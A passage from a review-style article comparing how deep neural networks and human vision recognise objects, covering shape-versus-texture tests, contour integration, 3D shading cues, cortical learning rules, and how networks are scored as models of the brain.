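Most of the test pictures also favour texture, because the borrowed texture fills the whole frame, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that replaced the background with white and then gradually faded the texture back in. An ImageNet ResNet's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background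 texture raised an ordinary network's shape bias about as much as training on repainted photographs did. Changing the test pictures can therefore make a network's vision look more human without any change to the network.

The texture cue is not pure texture either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) both point out that the style-transfer program copies colours and pieces of outline along with the surface pattern. A picture with "clock" texture may contain recognisable bits of clock, and a network that answers "clock" may have identified them by their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* adds that people answered by choosing among icons, which may have encouraged them to match outlines. That study weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other, and concluded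 that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, rather than texture.

The cue-conflict test also covers only 16 familiar categories, so it measures how a learner applies words it already knows. Psychologists who study shape bias in children usually measure how they extend a new word. They show children an object they have never seen, give it an invented name and ask which other objects share the name.

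Geirhos and colleagues found that shape bias and robustness rose together, but training on repainted photographs could have caused both. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects by training networks on different mixtures of photographs, edge drawings and repainted pictures. They found no clear relation between shape bias and robustness to damage such as noise and blur. Repainting improved robustness because it added variety, and the higher shape bias was a by-product. This fits the cow and camel example, in which variety stops the learner from relying on the shortcut, whether or not it then turns to shape.

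### Objects in fragments

In everyday scenes, objects are usually partly hidden, so only pieces of their outlines are visible. People see a whole pan even when most of a line drawing of it is missing, because the visual system joins pieces that line up, a process called contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) measured it in 50 people and 1,038 networks in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*.

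The researchers took photographs of 48 objects from 12 everyday categories, without backgrounds, and replaced each outline with small separate marks. Half of the participants saw dots, and the other half saw short line segments that followed the direction of the outline. The pictures came in nine levels of completeness, showing from 12% to 100% of the marks that fit along the outline without overlapping. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant chose one of the 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3%. All participants also saw complete line drawings and colour photographs.

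To get answers from networks with ImageNet's 1,000 outputs, the researchers grouped those outputs into the 12 categories. They also fitted a readout for every network, using 120 new fragmented pictures for each condition, practice that the people did not have. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent, worked out from the curves the researchers fitted to their results.

| Share of marks present | People | Networks with readout | Networks without |
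|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 25 | 7 |
| 35% | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| 100% | 83 | 44 | 15 |

Most networks recognised the complete line drawings nearly as well as people did but failed once the lines broke up, so the lack of colour and surface was not the main difficulty. Going from 12% to 100% of the marks raised accuracy by about 62 percentage points for people but only 19 for networks with a readout. GPT-4o was an exception and came close to human accuracy without a readout.

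Training set size best predicted a network's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation between networks. The computing used per image had a correlation of only 0.33, and the type of network mattered less than either. Networks began to approach human accuracy only after training on about 5 billion images.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also compared how accurately people and networks name pictures made of line segments and pictures made of dots. Only the segments show which way the outline runs, so an observer who joins contours should do better with them. The researchers call this difference, accuracy with segments minus accuracy with dots, the integration bias. It was large in people and smaller on average in networks, where it grew with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.59). Among 50 networks they tested on ImageNet-C, those with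 a larger integration bias were also more robust (a correlation of 0.67), though large training sets may explain both.

The researchers conclude that networks can learn contour integration from data without having it built in. Neuroscientists have usually attributed the skill to sideways connections between neurons in V1, which these networks lack. The experiment shows that such wiring isn't necessary, but not that people acquire the skill without it. The amount of training data is a reason to doubt that they do. Five billion images is about 20 times the highest count of a five-year-old's fixations, and the preschoolers whom Ayzenberg and Lourenco tested could already recognise objects with partly deleted outlines. But the participants here were adults, who have made about 2 billion fixations by the same count. Lonnqvist and colleagues point out that photographers usually choose a clear view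 of their subject, so web images give a network few examples of partly hidden objects. Fewer images might be enough if they looked more like what people see.

Direct practice has a similar effect at a much smaller scale. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small ResNets on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures. The networks' shape bias rose above that of a ResNet trained on repainted photographs, while their accuracy on colour photographs fell slightly. The researchers infer that joining contours leads to shape bias, but training with dots alone, which have no direction, had the same effect. A simpler explanation is that the fragmented pictures contain no surface texture, so the networks had to recognise objects by other cues.

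### The arrangement of the parts

*MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, describes a 2022 experiment in which Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested whether networks recognise silhouettes by their overall shape or only by local features. In one version, they split the silhouette into two pieces that lay side by side. In another, called "Frankenstein", they kept most of the local features but distorted the overall arrangement. People did much worse on both than on whole silhouettes. The networks did about as well on the Frankenstein silhouettes as on whole ones, and attempts to train them to use the overall form failed.

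This comparison avoids the main weakness of silhouette tests, because whole and rearranged silhouettes are equally unlike photographs. The networks' high score on the rearranged silhouettes shows that they were using local outline, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* also concludes, and that the arrangement of the parts added nothing. York University's *Even smartest AI models don’t match human visual processing* (2022) describes this as a potentially dangerous shortcut. Networks can learn it easily because a bear's parts are in the right places in every photograph, so no training image penalises a network for ignoring their arrangement.

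Later networks are better at recognizing whole shapes. *Visual Anagrams* tests networks on pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged differently to show different objects. A network that only registers which pieces are present cannot get both right. Scores varied widely between networks, and the best were ViTs trained without labels, such as DINOv2, or with captions. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) still consider it an open question whether any current design sees whole shapes as people do.

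Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the widest recent comparison in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no outline. Still others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed the overall outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left.

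The silhouette result may partly reflect distribution shift, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to invent the cue-conflict test. Distribution shift is a weaker explanation for the networks' failure to match people across all the conditions, because the conditions differ from ordinary photographs in different ways. That failure also fits the low error consistency between people and networks.

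### Shading and solid form

Outlines are only part of an object's shape. Shading, and the shadows one part casts on another, also show how a surface curves. Style transfer blurs these cues and a silhouette removes them. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, kept these cues by starting from computer models of solid objects. They took 100 models in ten categories, such as elephants and mugs, rendered each from 12 angles on a black background, and covered each view with each of 100 textures from the same ten categories. This gave 120,000 pictures with shading, and a second set of 120,000 showed the same outlines with flat texture.

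On the flat pictures, five networks named the shape 35% of the time and the texture 27%, a shape bias of 35 / 62 ≈ 56%. Shading raised the shape bias to 70%. One of the networks, an ordinary ImageNet ResNet, had a shape bias of 56% even without shading, so the strong texture preference found in 2018 did not appear here. One likely reason is that the texture covered only the object. Training on repainted or blurred photographs raises the cue-conflict score considerably, but it added only two or three points on the flat pictures.

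People still did far better. Told to name the shape, 125 students were right 87% of the time on flat pictures and 92% on pictures with shading. The networks had received no such instruction, but this cannot explain the gap, because they would score only about 61% even if their texture answers were counted as correct.

Shading helped people more at unusual viewing angles, but it helped networks more at usual ones. When the object faced the viewer or stood in profile, people scored 95% with or without shading. At unusual angles, such as an elephant seen from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained 12 points from shading at the usual angles and 8 at the unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern, which helps most when similar views were common in training.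 The inference is plausible, but the human evidence is weaker than it looks because people who already score 95% have little room to improve.

Cutler and colleagues then asked whether the networks lacked information about shape or gave it too little weight. When they retrained only the final layer of the ViT to name shapes, the share of shaded objects it named by shape rose from 62% to 97.7%, so its frozen features already contained most of the information it needed. On the flat pictures it reached 83.4%. When the researchers retrained all the weights, using only shaded objects seen from the usual angles, the network named 97.2% of the flat outlines seen from unusual angles, better than people. However, the same 100 object models appeared in training and testing, so these scores do not show how well the network would recognize an elephant of a different build.

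The missing ingredient in ordinary training may be experience of objects from many sides. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested networks that learned from sequences of views together with information about the viewer's own movement. These were the first networks to match human accuracy in the paper's experiments on three-dimensional shape. A child walking around a table also gets changing views and information about their own movement, which a collection of separate photographs does not provide.

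## What neuroscience does not yet know about biological vision

Neuroscientists can describe well what neurons in the ventral stream respond to, but they have only a partial account of how those responses arise and how experience changes them. In an artificial network, researchers can list every weight and state the rule that set it. If children learn to see from fewer images than networks do, the reason could lie in how synapses (the junctions between neurons) change, in connections that most networks lack, in how the eyes sample a scene, or in the wiring itself. Engineers would have to copy something different in each case.

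### How synapses change during learning

Backpropagation changes each weight according to its effect on one overall error, but nobody knows what the cortex does instead. The best-known proposal, from the psychologist Donald Hebb, is that neurons which are active together strengthen the connections between them. Such a rule needs no labels, but it doesn't take into account whether a change helped the animal recognise anything.

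One can at least ask whether visual cortex needs rewards or corrections in order to learn. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, had mice run through virtual corridors whose walls showed crops of natural textures, such as leaves. One group could get water in one corridor but not in the other. A second group ran through the same corridors without any rewards. The researchers recorded between 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once in V1 and the surrounding visual areas, and measured how well each neuron separated the two corridors:

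d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. For example, a neuron that averages 5.0 in one corridor and 4.4 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, just qualifies. Its activity at any one moment is a poor guide to which corridor the mouse is in, but thousands of such neurons together are a good guide.

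After training, the higher visual areas toward the middle of the brain had many more selective neurons, and the increase was similar with and without rewards. Both groups also became better at separating two leaf patterns, although the unrewarded mice had no reason to tell them apart. Running past plain stripes did not have these effects. In the areas further forward, only the rewarded mice developed a signal that grew as they expected water and stopped when it arrived.

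Zhong and colleagues then tested whether unrewarded experience speeds up later learning. Eleven mice spent ten days running past textures without rewards, seven ran past stripes and five had no such exposure. All of them then learned which of two textured corridors gave water. Only the mice that already knew the textures told the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water, though all three groups did well by the fifth day of training. This closely resembles pretraining followed by a readout, and it supports counting a child's unlabelled looking as training. But the mice had practised on the same textures they were later tested on, so the benefit may come from familiarity with those patterns rather than better vision in general.

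The recordings show that neurons' activity changed, but not which synapses changed or by what rule. Zhong and colleagues name several candidate rules, including a newer one that can link events seconds apart. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* tests another, in which neurons strengthen connections as Hebb proposed and also learn to predict what comes next. The researchers used it to simulate an experiment by Nuo Li and James DiCarlo, who swapped one object for another while a monkey's eyes were moving toward it. With repetition, IT neurons began to respond more similarly to the two objects. A rule of this kind would let a child learn from every glance, but it has not yet been shown to need fewer images, since the simulated network first went through its training pictures 800 times.

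The cortex's learning rule matters because two learners with the same images and the same wiring can still differ in how much they learn from each image. If the cortex uses something close to today's self-supervised learning, the amount of data a network needs is a fair guide to the amount the brain needs. Evidence from mice may not settle this for people. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that networks trained to match views of the same image predicted mouse cortex much better than networks trained with labels, whereas the two kinds had predicted primate cortex about equally well.

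### Feedback and sideways connections

Most image networks pass a picture through their layers once. In the cortex, higher areas also send signals back to lower ones, and neurons within an area connect to one another. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) write in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that these recurrent connections play key roles in primate vision, and they cite a 2019 study that found recurrent circuits critical to rapid object recognition. What the circuits compute is less clear. They might join pieces of a contour, pick out one object from its surroundings, carry signals that guide learning in the lower areas, or do all of these at different times.

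Recurrence could reduce the training data a network needs because it reuses weights. If a layer has a million weights and its output passes through it four more times, the image goes through five stages of processing. A one-way network with five separate layers of that size would need five million weights. Reusing weights over time builds in the assumption that the same operation is useful again on its own result, much as a CNN builds in the assumption that the same filter is useful everywhere in the image. If that assumption suits vision, a recurrent network should need fewer examples because it has fewer weights to learn.

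The lack of recurrent wiring could help explain why Lonnqvist and colleagues' one-way networks needed billions of images before they joined broken outlines nearly as well as people, but it is unknown whether adding such wiring would have reduced that number. Feedback probably contributes little to babies' earliest categories, because their brains group pictures by category before many feedback connections have grown.

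### Eye movements and the centre of the retina

People point the fovea, the small central region of the retina that sees sharply, at something new two or three times a second. Seeing sharply only at the center could reduce the amount of visual data a learner has to process. For example, an eye that took in five nested squares of 64 by 64 pixels, each covering twice the width of the one inside it, would cover a scene 1,024 pixels wide using 20,480 values. An evenly sharp image of the same scene has about 1.05 million pixels, 51 times as many.

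The nested squares also help with recognising objects at different sizes. When a viewer halves the distance to a cup, the cup's image doubles in width and makes roughly the same pattern one square further out. A learner that applies the same filters to every square can therefore recognise the cup at several sizes after seeing it at one. Han and colleagues reproduced people's tolerance for changes in size with a network that worked in much this way.

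In human vision, the eye has to move, and the brain has to decide where to look and combine what it finds. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' networks benefited from following an adult's recorded gaze, but they did not choose where to look. Nobody knows how much a child gains from choosing its own views, because nobody can raise a child whose gaze another person controls. If the gain is large, a count of fixations understates what a child receives compared with a network trained on the same number of random photographs, because the child selects each view to answer some question.

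### The wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was "no use asking for the impossible", such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the activity of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has since come close. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in V1 and three neighbouring areas while a mouse watched videos (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). They then cut the tissue into almost 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing most of them with electron microscopes. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

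Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the map to test whether neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect. Because such neurons might also simply lie closer together, the researchers compared each neuron's true partners with neurons whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its outgoing fibre but formed no synapse with it. The true partners' responses were more similar to the neuron's own, both within and between areas, including for feedback connections.

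Ding and colleagues trained a network to imitate the recorded neurons so they could separate what each neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds. Similarity in what neurons responded to predicted the synapses between them better than closeness did, but similarity in where they responded did not. Recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task also tended to connect units with similar responses, and breaking those connections hurt performance more than breaking random ones.

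The pattern could come from experience or arise without it. Hebb's rule would produce it from experience, since neurons that respond to the same things are active together. Activity before birth, or chemical markers, could produce it without any seeing. The recurrent networks show only that training is sufficient. A map of one adult mouse can't show how the wiring arose. That would take maps of animals at several ages, or of animals raised with different things to look at. The tracing also still requires a lot of human checking, and Ding and colleagues' analysis follows the outgoing fibres of 148 neurons, about 0.2% of those recorded.

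If most of this wiring exists before the eyes open, a young animal would begin with something like a partly trained network. If the wiring forms only with use, the animal would have to learn from early experience what many networks learn from ImageNet.

### How researchers score networks as models of the brain

Because researchers do not know the mechanisms, they often compare networks with brains by measuring how well a network predicts brain activity. They show the same pictures to both and take the values from one layer of the network, usually the one that predicts best. For each recorded neuron, or small patch of a brain scan, they find the weighted sum of those values that best fits its responses to some of the pictures. They then use the same weights to predict its responses to pictures not used in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.

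Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Researchers estimate the highest correlation that the noise allows and divide the model's correlation by it. If the limit is 0.8 and the model reaches 0.4, its score is 0.5.

The weighted sum can have more weights than there are pictures to fit them to. Many sets of weights then fit the responses equally well, and a penalty on large weights determines which set is used. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 networks by reducing each picture to 30,000 numbers, so each recorded neuron had 30,000 weights. One of its monkey datasets has only 3,200 pictures.

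The result also depends on how much brain data the researchers have. Of the factors Gokce and colleagues varied, the number of pictures used to fit the weights made the largest difference. On four of their datasets, the fitted curve rises toward a perfect score as that number grows without limit, although such a curve is unreliable far beyond the data. Scores also vary with the recording method. With the same kind of fit, average scores ranged from 0.80 for one set of recordings inside monkeys' brains to 0.25 for one set of recordings from people's scalps. A score is therefore useful for comparing networks on the same recordings, but it is not the percentage of the brain that a network has explained.

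### Good predictions from a different mechanism

A model can predict a neuron's responses well from a feature that does not affect the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to pointed ears, and a network has a unit that responds to fur. Among 100 test photographs, 45 show both, 45 show neither, 5 show only pointed ears and 5 show only fur. The unit's output correlates with the neuron's response at 0.8. If the researchers test with drawings and toys in which pointed ears and fur occur independently, the correlation is zero.

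Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that much of the evidence for networks as models of vision shows good prediction without showing that networks work the way vision does. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly but works in a completely different way. In one experiment they describe, researchers added small patches of pixels to training photographs, in positions that gave away the category, and the network learned to use the patches. For some arrangements of the patches, the similarities between its responses to different pictures still matched those in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT) as well as the similarities in a network trained on unaltered photographs did.

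Bowers and colleagues also raise problems with the data:

- When they wrote, the IT part of Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks as brain models, rested on three monkeys and two very similar sets of images.
- Networks' scores on its two V1 datasets correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on the first and below 110th on the second.
- Untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well.
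- Networks whose features vary along more independent directions predict better, whatever their design, perhaps because the weighted sum then has more to choose from.

They propose testing networks as psychologists test people, by changing one property of an image at a time and checking whether networks and people respond in the same way. They also doubt that recognition is the right goal for training a model of vision. In their view, the function of the visual system is to infer what objects in the world caused the image, and naming those objects is only one use of the result.

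Replies to the critique have mostly accepted the failures but disagreed about the cause. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre blamed the usual image collections and training routines. In their 2025 paper with Feng, they consider whether networks are the right kind of model at all. Networks that had also learned which parts of an image people find important became better at predicting IT, and the researchers conclude that the approach is still workable. This answers the claim that networks cannot be made more like people, but not the objection to prediction scores, because the evidence includes a better score for predicting IT.

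*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) proposes that networks predict brain activity well because they share texture-like features with the visual system, not representations of an object's overall form. It starts from the observation that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting brain activity.

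*Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (Loke, Soerensen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, shows one way to test the idea. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed photographs, versions showing only the object, and versions scrambled into texture with no recognizable object. When people looked at the ordinary photographs, network features computed from the textures predicted their brain activity almost as well as features computed from the photographs themselves. Predictions were best when people looked at the textures. All five network designs, including a ViT, gave this result.

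The experiment is good evidence that a network can score well without representing whole objects, but weaker evidence that the brain doesn't represent them. Scalp recordings blend the activity of large regions and could miss information that particular IT neurons carry. The researchers also made the textures by matching the features of a CNN, VGG-19, so the pictures kept the information that such a network encodes. Texture-like features in the cortex are also compatible with people's strong preference for shape, because a later stage could give most weight to the fewer signals that carry shape.

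In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) found no connection between how well CNNs score as models of the visual system and how closely their texture features match human perception of textures. Systems that share texture-like features therefore don't necessarily perceive textures alike.

### More accurate networks and the fit to the brain

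For several years after 2013, the networks that recognised objects best also best predicted the responses of neurons in IT, and many researchers hoped that progress in AI would also explain vision. Linsley and colleagues report that this relation has reversed. On the IT recordings in Brain-Score, the fit improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best-fitting ones explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the best fit is lower.

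The same turn appeared in a second set of recordings, which mapped how IT neurons respond to different parts of a scene. Of the hundreds of public networks tested, 111 were about as accurate as people on ImageNet and four were more accurate. EVA-02, one of the four, predicted IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. Better accuracy and larger training sets went with a better fit to IT among the less accurate networks, but neither design nor training data explained the differences in fit among the more accurate ones.

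Gokce and colleagues found that networks' fit to the brain levels off as accuracy rises, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it declines. Gokce and colleagues averaged over eight datasets from monkeys and people, and used networks trained on systematically varied amounts of data. More accurate networks still scored slightly higher on average, but the gains shrank. Linsley and colleagues traced the best fit at each level of accuracy among networks that many teams had built for other purposes. The decline may therefore depend on the choice of networks and recordings. Neither group found that scaling up ordinary training further produces a much better model of the brain.

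*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), an earlier comparison of over 600 networks, found that larger networks kept getting better at matching people's recognition behaviour after their fit to the brain had stopped improving.

### Adding biological parts to networks

Another way to test whether a feature of the brain matters is to build it into a network and see what improves. The early stages of vision are the easiest to copy. Linsley and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which adding a simulation of V1 to the front of a CNN made it more robust. Models of these stages can also be small. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes an automated search for models whose operations researchers can read and which have fewer than 100,000 weights. These models predicted early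 visual cortex as well as the far larger AlexNet but were less accurate for the higher areas (0.317 against 0.391). Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* reports on Cowley and colleagues' compact models of V4, which also suggest that very large networks may not be needed.

Small models of early vision make it more plausible that a genome could specify much of early vision, but they do not show that the rest of the visual system would then need fewer training images. Passi and colleagues, for example, found that their partly hand-built network had an advantage only when training images were scarce.

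Recurrent networks are the clearest case of a biological feature substituting for training data. Gokce and colleagues found that CORnet-S, a recurrent CNN modelled on the ventral stream, predicted brain activity well after very little pretraining, when ViTs were still far behind. With more training the gap narrowed, and ViTs could overtake it. CNNs and ViTs show the same crossover in ImageNet accuracy. Ayzenberg and Lourenco used outline drawings to test something closer to recognition. Their recurrent network performed about as well as a ConvNeXt trained on far more images, though the two also differed in design.

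Recurrence has not led networks to make the same kinds of mistakes as people, and those of the recurrent network CORnet-S resembled a ResNet's. Bowers and colleagues describe a more demanding set of human scans in which CORnet-S was also among the networks that failed to match brain activity closely. Recurrent networks are slow, and Linsley and colleagues write that they are hard to scale up because they are poorly suited to the chips used for training. Most tests therefore use small networks, and nobody knows whether the early advantage of recurrence would hold in networks as large as DINOv3.

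Lu and colleagues trained networks on degraded images, which imitates a baby's eyesight but not the brain's wiring. This made the networks more robust and more reliant on shape, though one version was slightly less accurate on clean photographs. It did not reduce the number of images the networks needed.

Researchers can also train networks directly on brain recordings, without specifying the mechanism. Gokce and colleagues continued training a small ViT on pictures paired with recordings, alternating with ordinary ImageNet training. The average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement usually carried over to other recordings, even of a different type, which suggests it reflects something about brains and not only one dataset. However, it was small, and the two CNNs in the comparison gained even less.

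### Whether anything is missing

These additions have brought modest gains, and one explanation is that the models were not missing any essential mechanism. On this view, a general learning method with enough varied experience learns the features that any good visual system needs, and the brain's circuits are one of several ways to produce them.

Several results support the idea that networks of different designs can learn similar solutions. Gokce and colleagues found that networks of very different design become more alike in their fit to the brain as training grows. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 directions along which networks' responses vary and found that some recur across designs and training goals, including some that encode meaning as well as simple image properties. The networks that learned contour integration without sideways wiring are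 another example, and Orhan's projection for a generic network trained on a few years' worth of video fits the same idea. Linsley and colleagues want models built on biology, but they also allow that a less constrained network with the right data and objective could learn what recurrent circuits compute.

The convergence is weaker support than it appears, because the networks level off at a similar point, below the maximum the recordings allow. They may agree because they have things in common, such as training on still photographs that people chose to take, rather than because every visual system must reach the same solution. If the August 2026 paper is right about texture, the features the networks share are also not the ones people rely on most to recognise an object by its form.

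As a middle course, Linsley and colleagues propose keeping the large generic networks but changing what they learn from. They suggest training the networks in simulated worlds they can move through, where objects persist and change appearance smoothly, with training goals suited to that experience. Smaller attempts have had mixed results, which they attribute partly to the small scale. They also expect that training will not produce some features of the brain, such as its orderly maps and the noise in its neurons. They leave open whether those features are useful or only by-products of building a visual system from cells.

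The disagreement is partly about whether generic learning can acquire a skill and partly about how much experience it needs. A network that learns a skill from billions of images shows that generic learning can acquire it, but not that it can do so with the amount of experience a child gets. To test whether it can, researchers would have to train a large generic network on a few years of child-like video and compare its learning curve with that of the same network with one biological part added. Recordings from children are still far too short for this.
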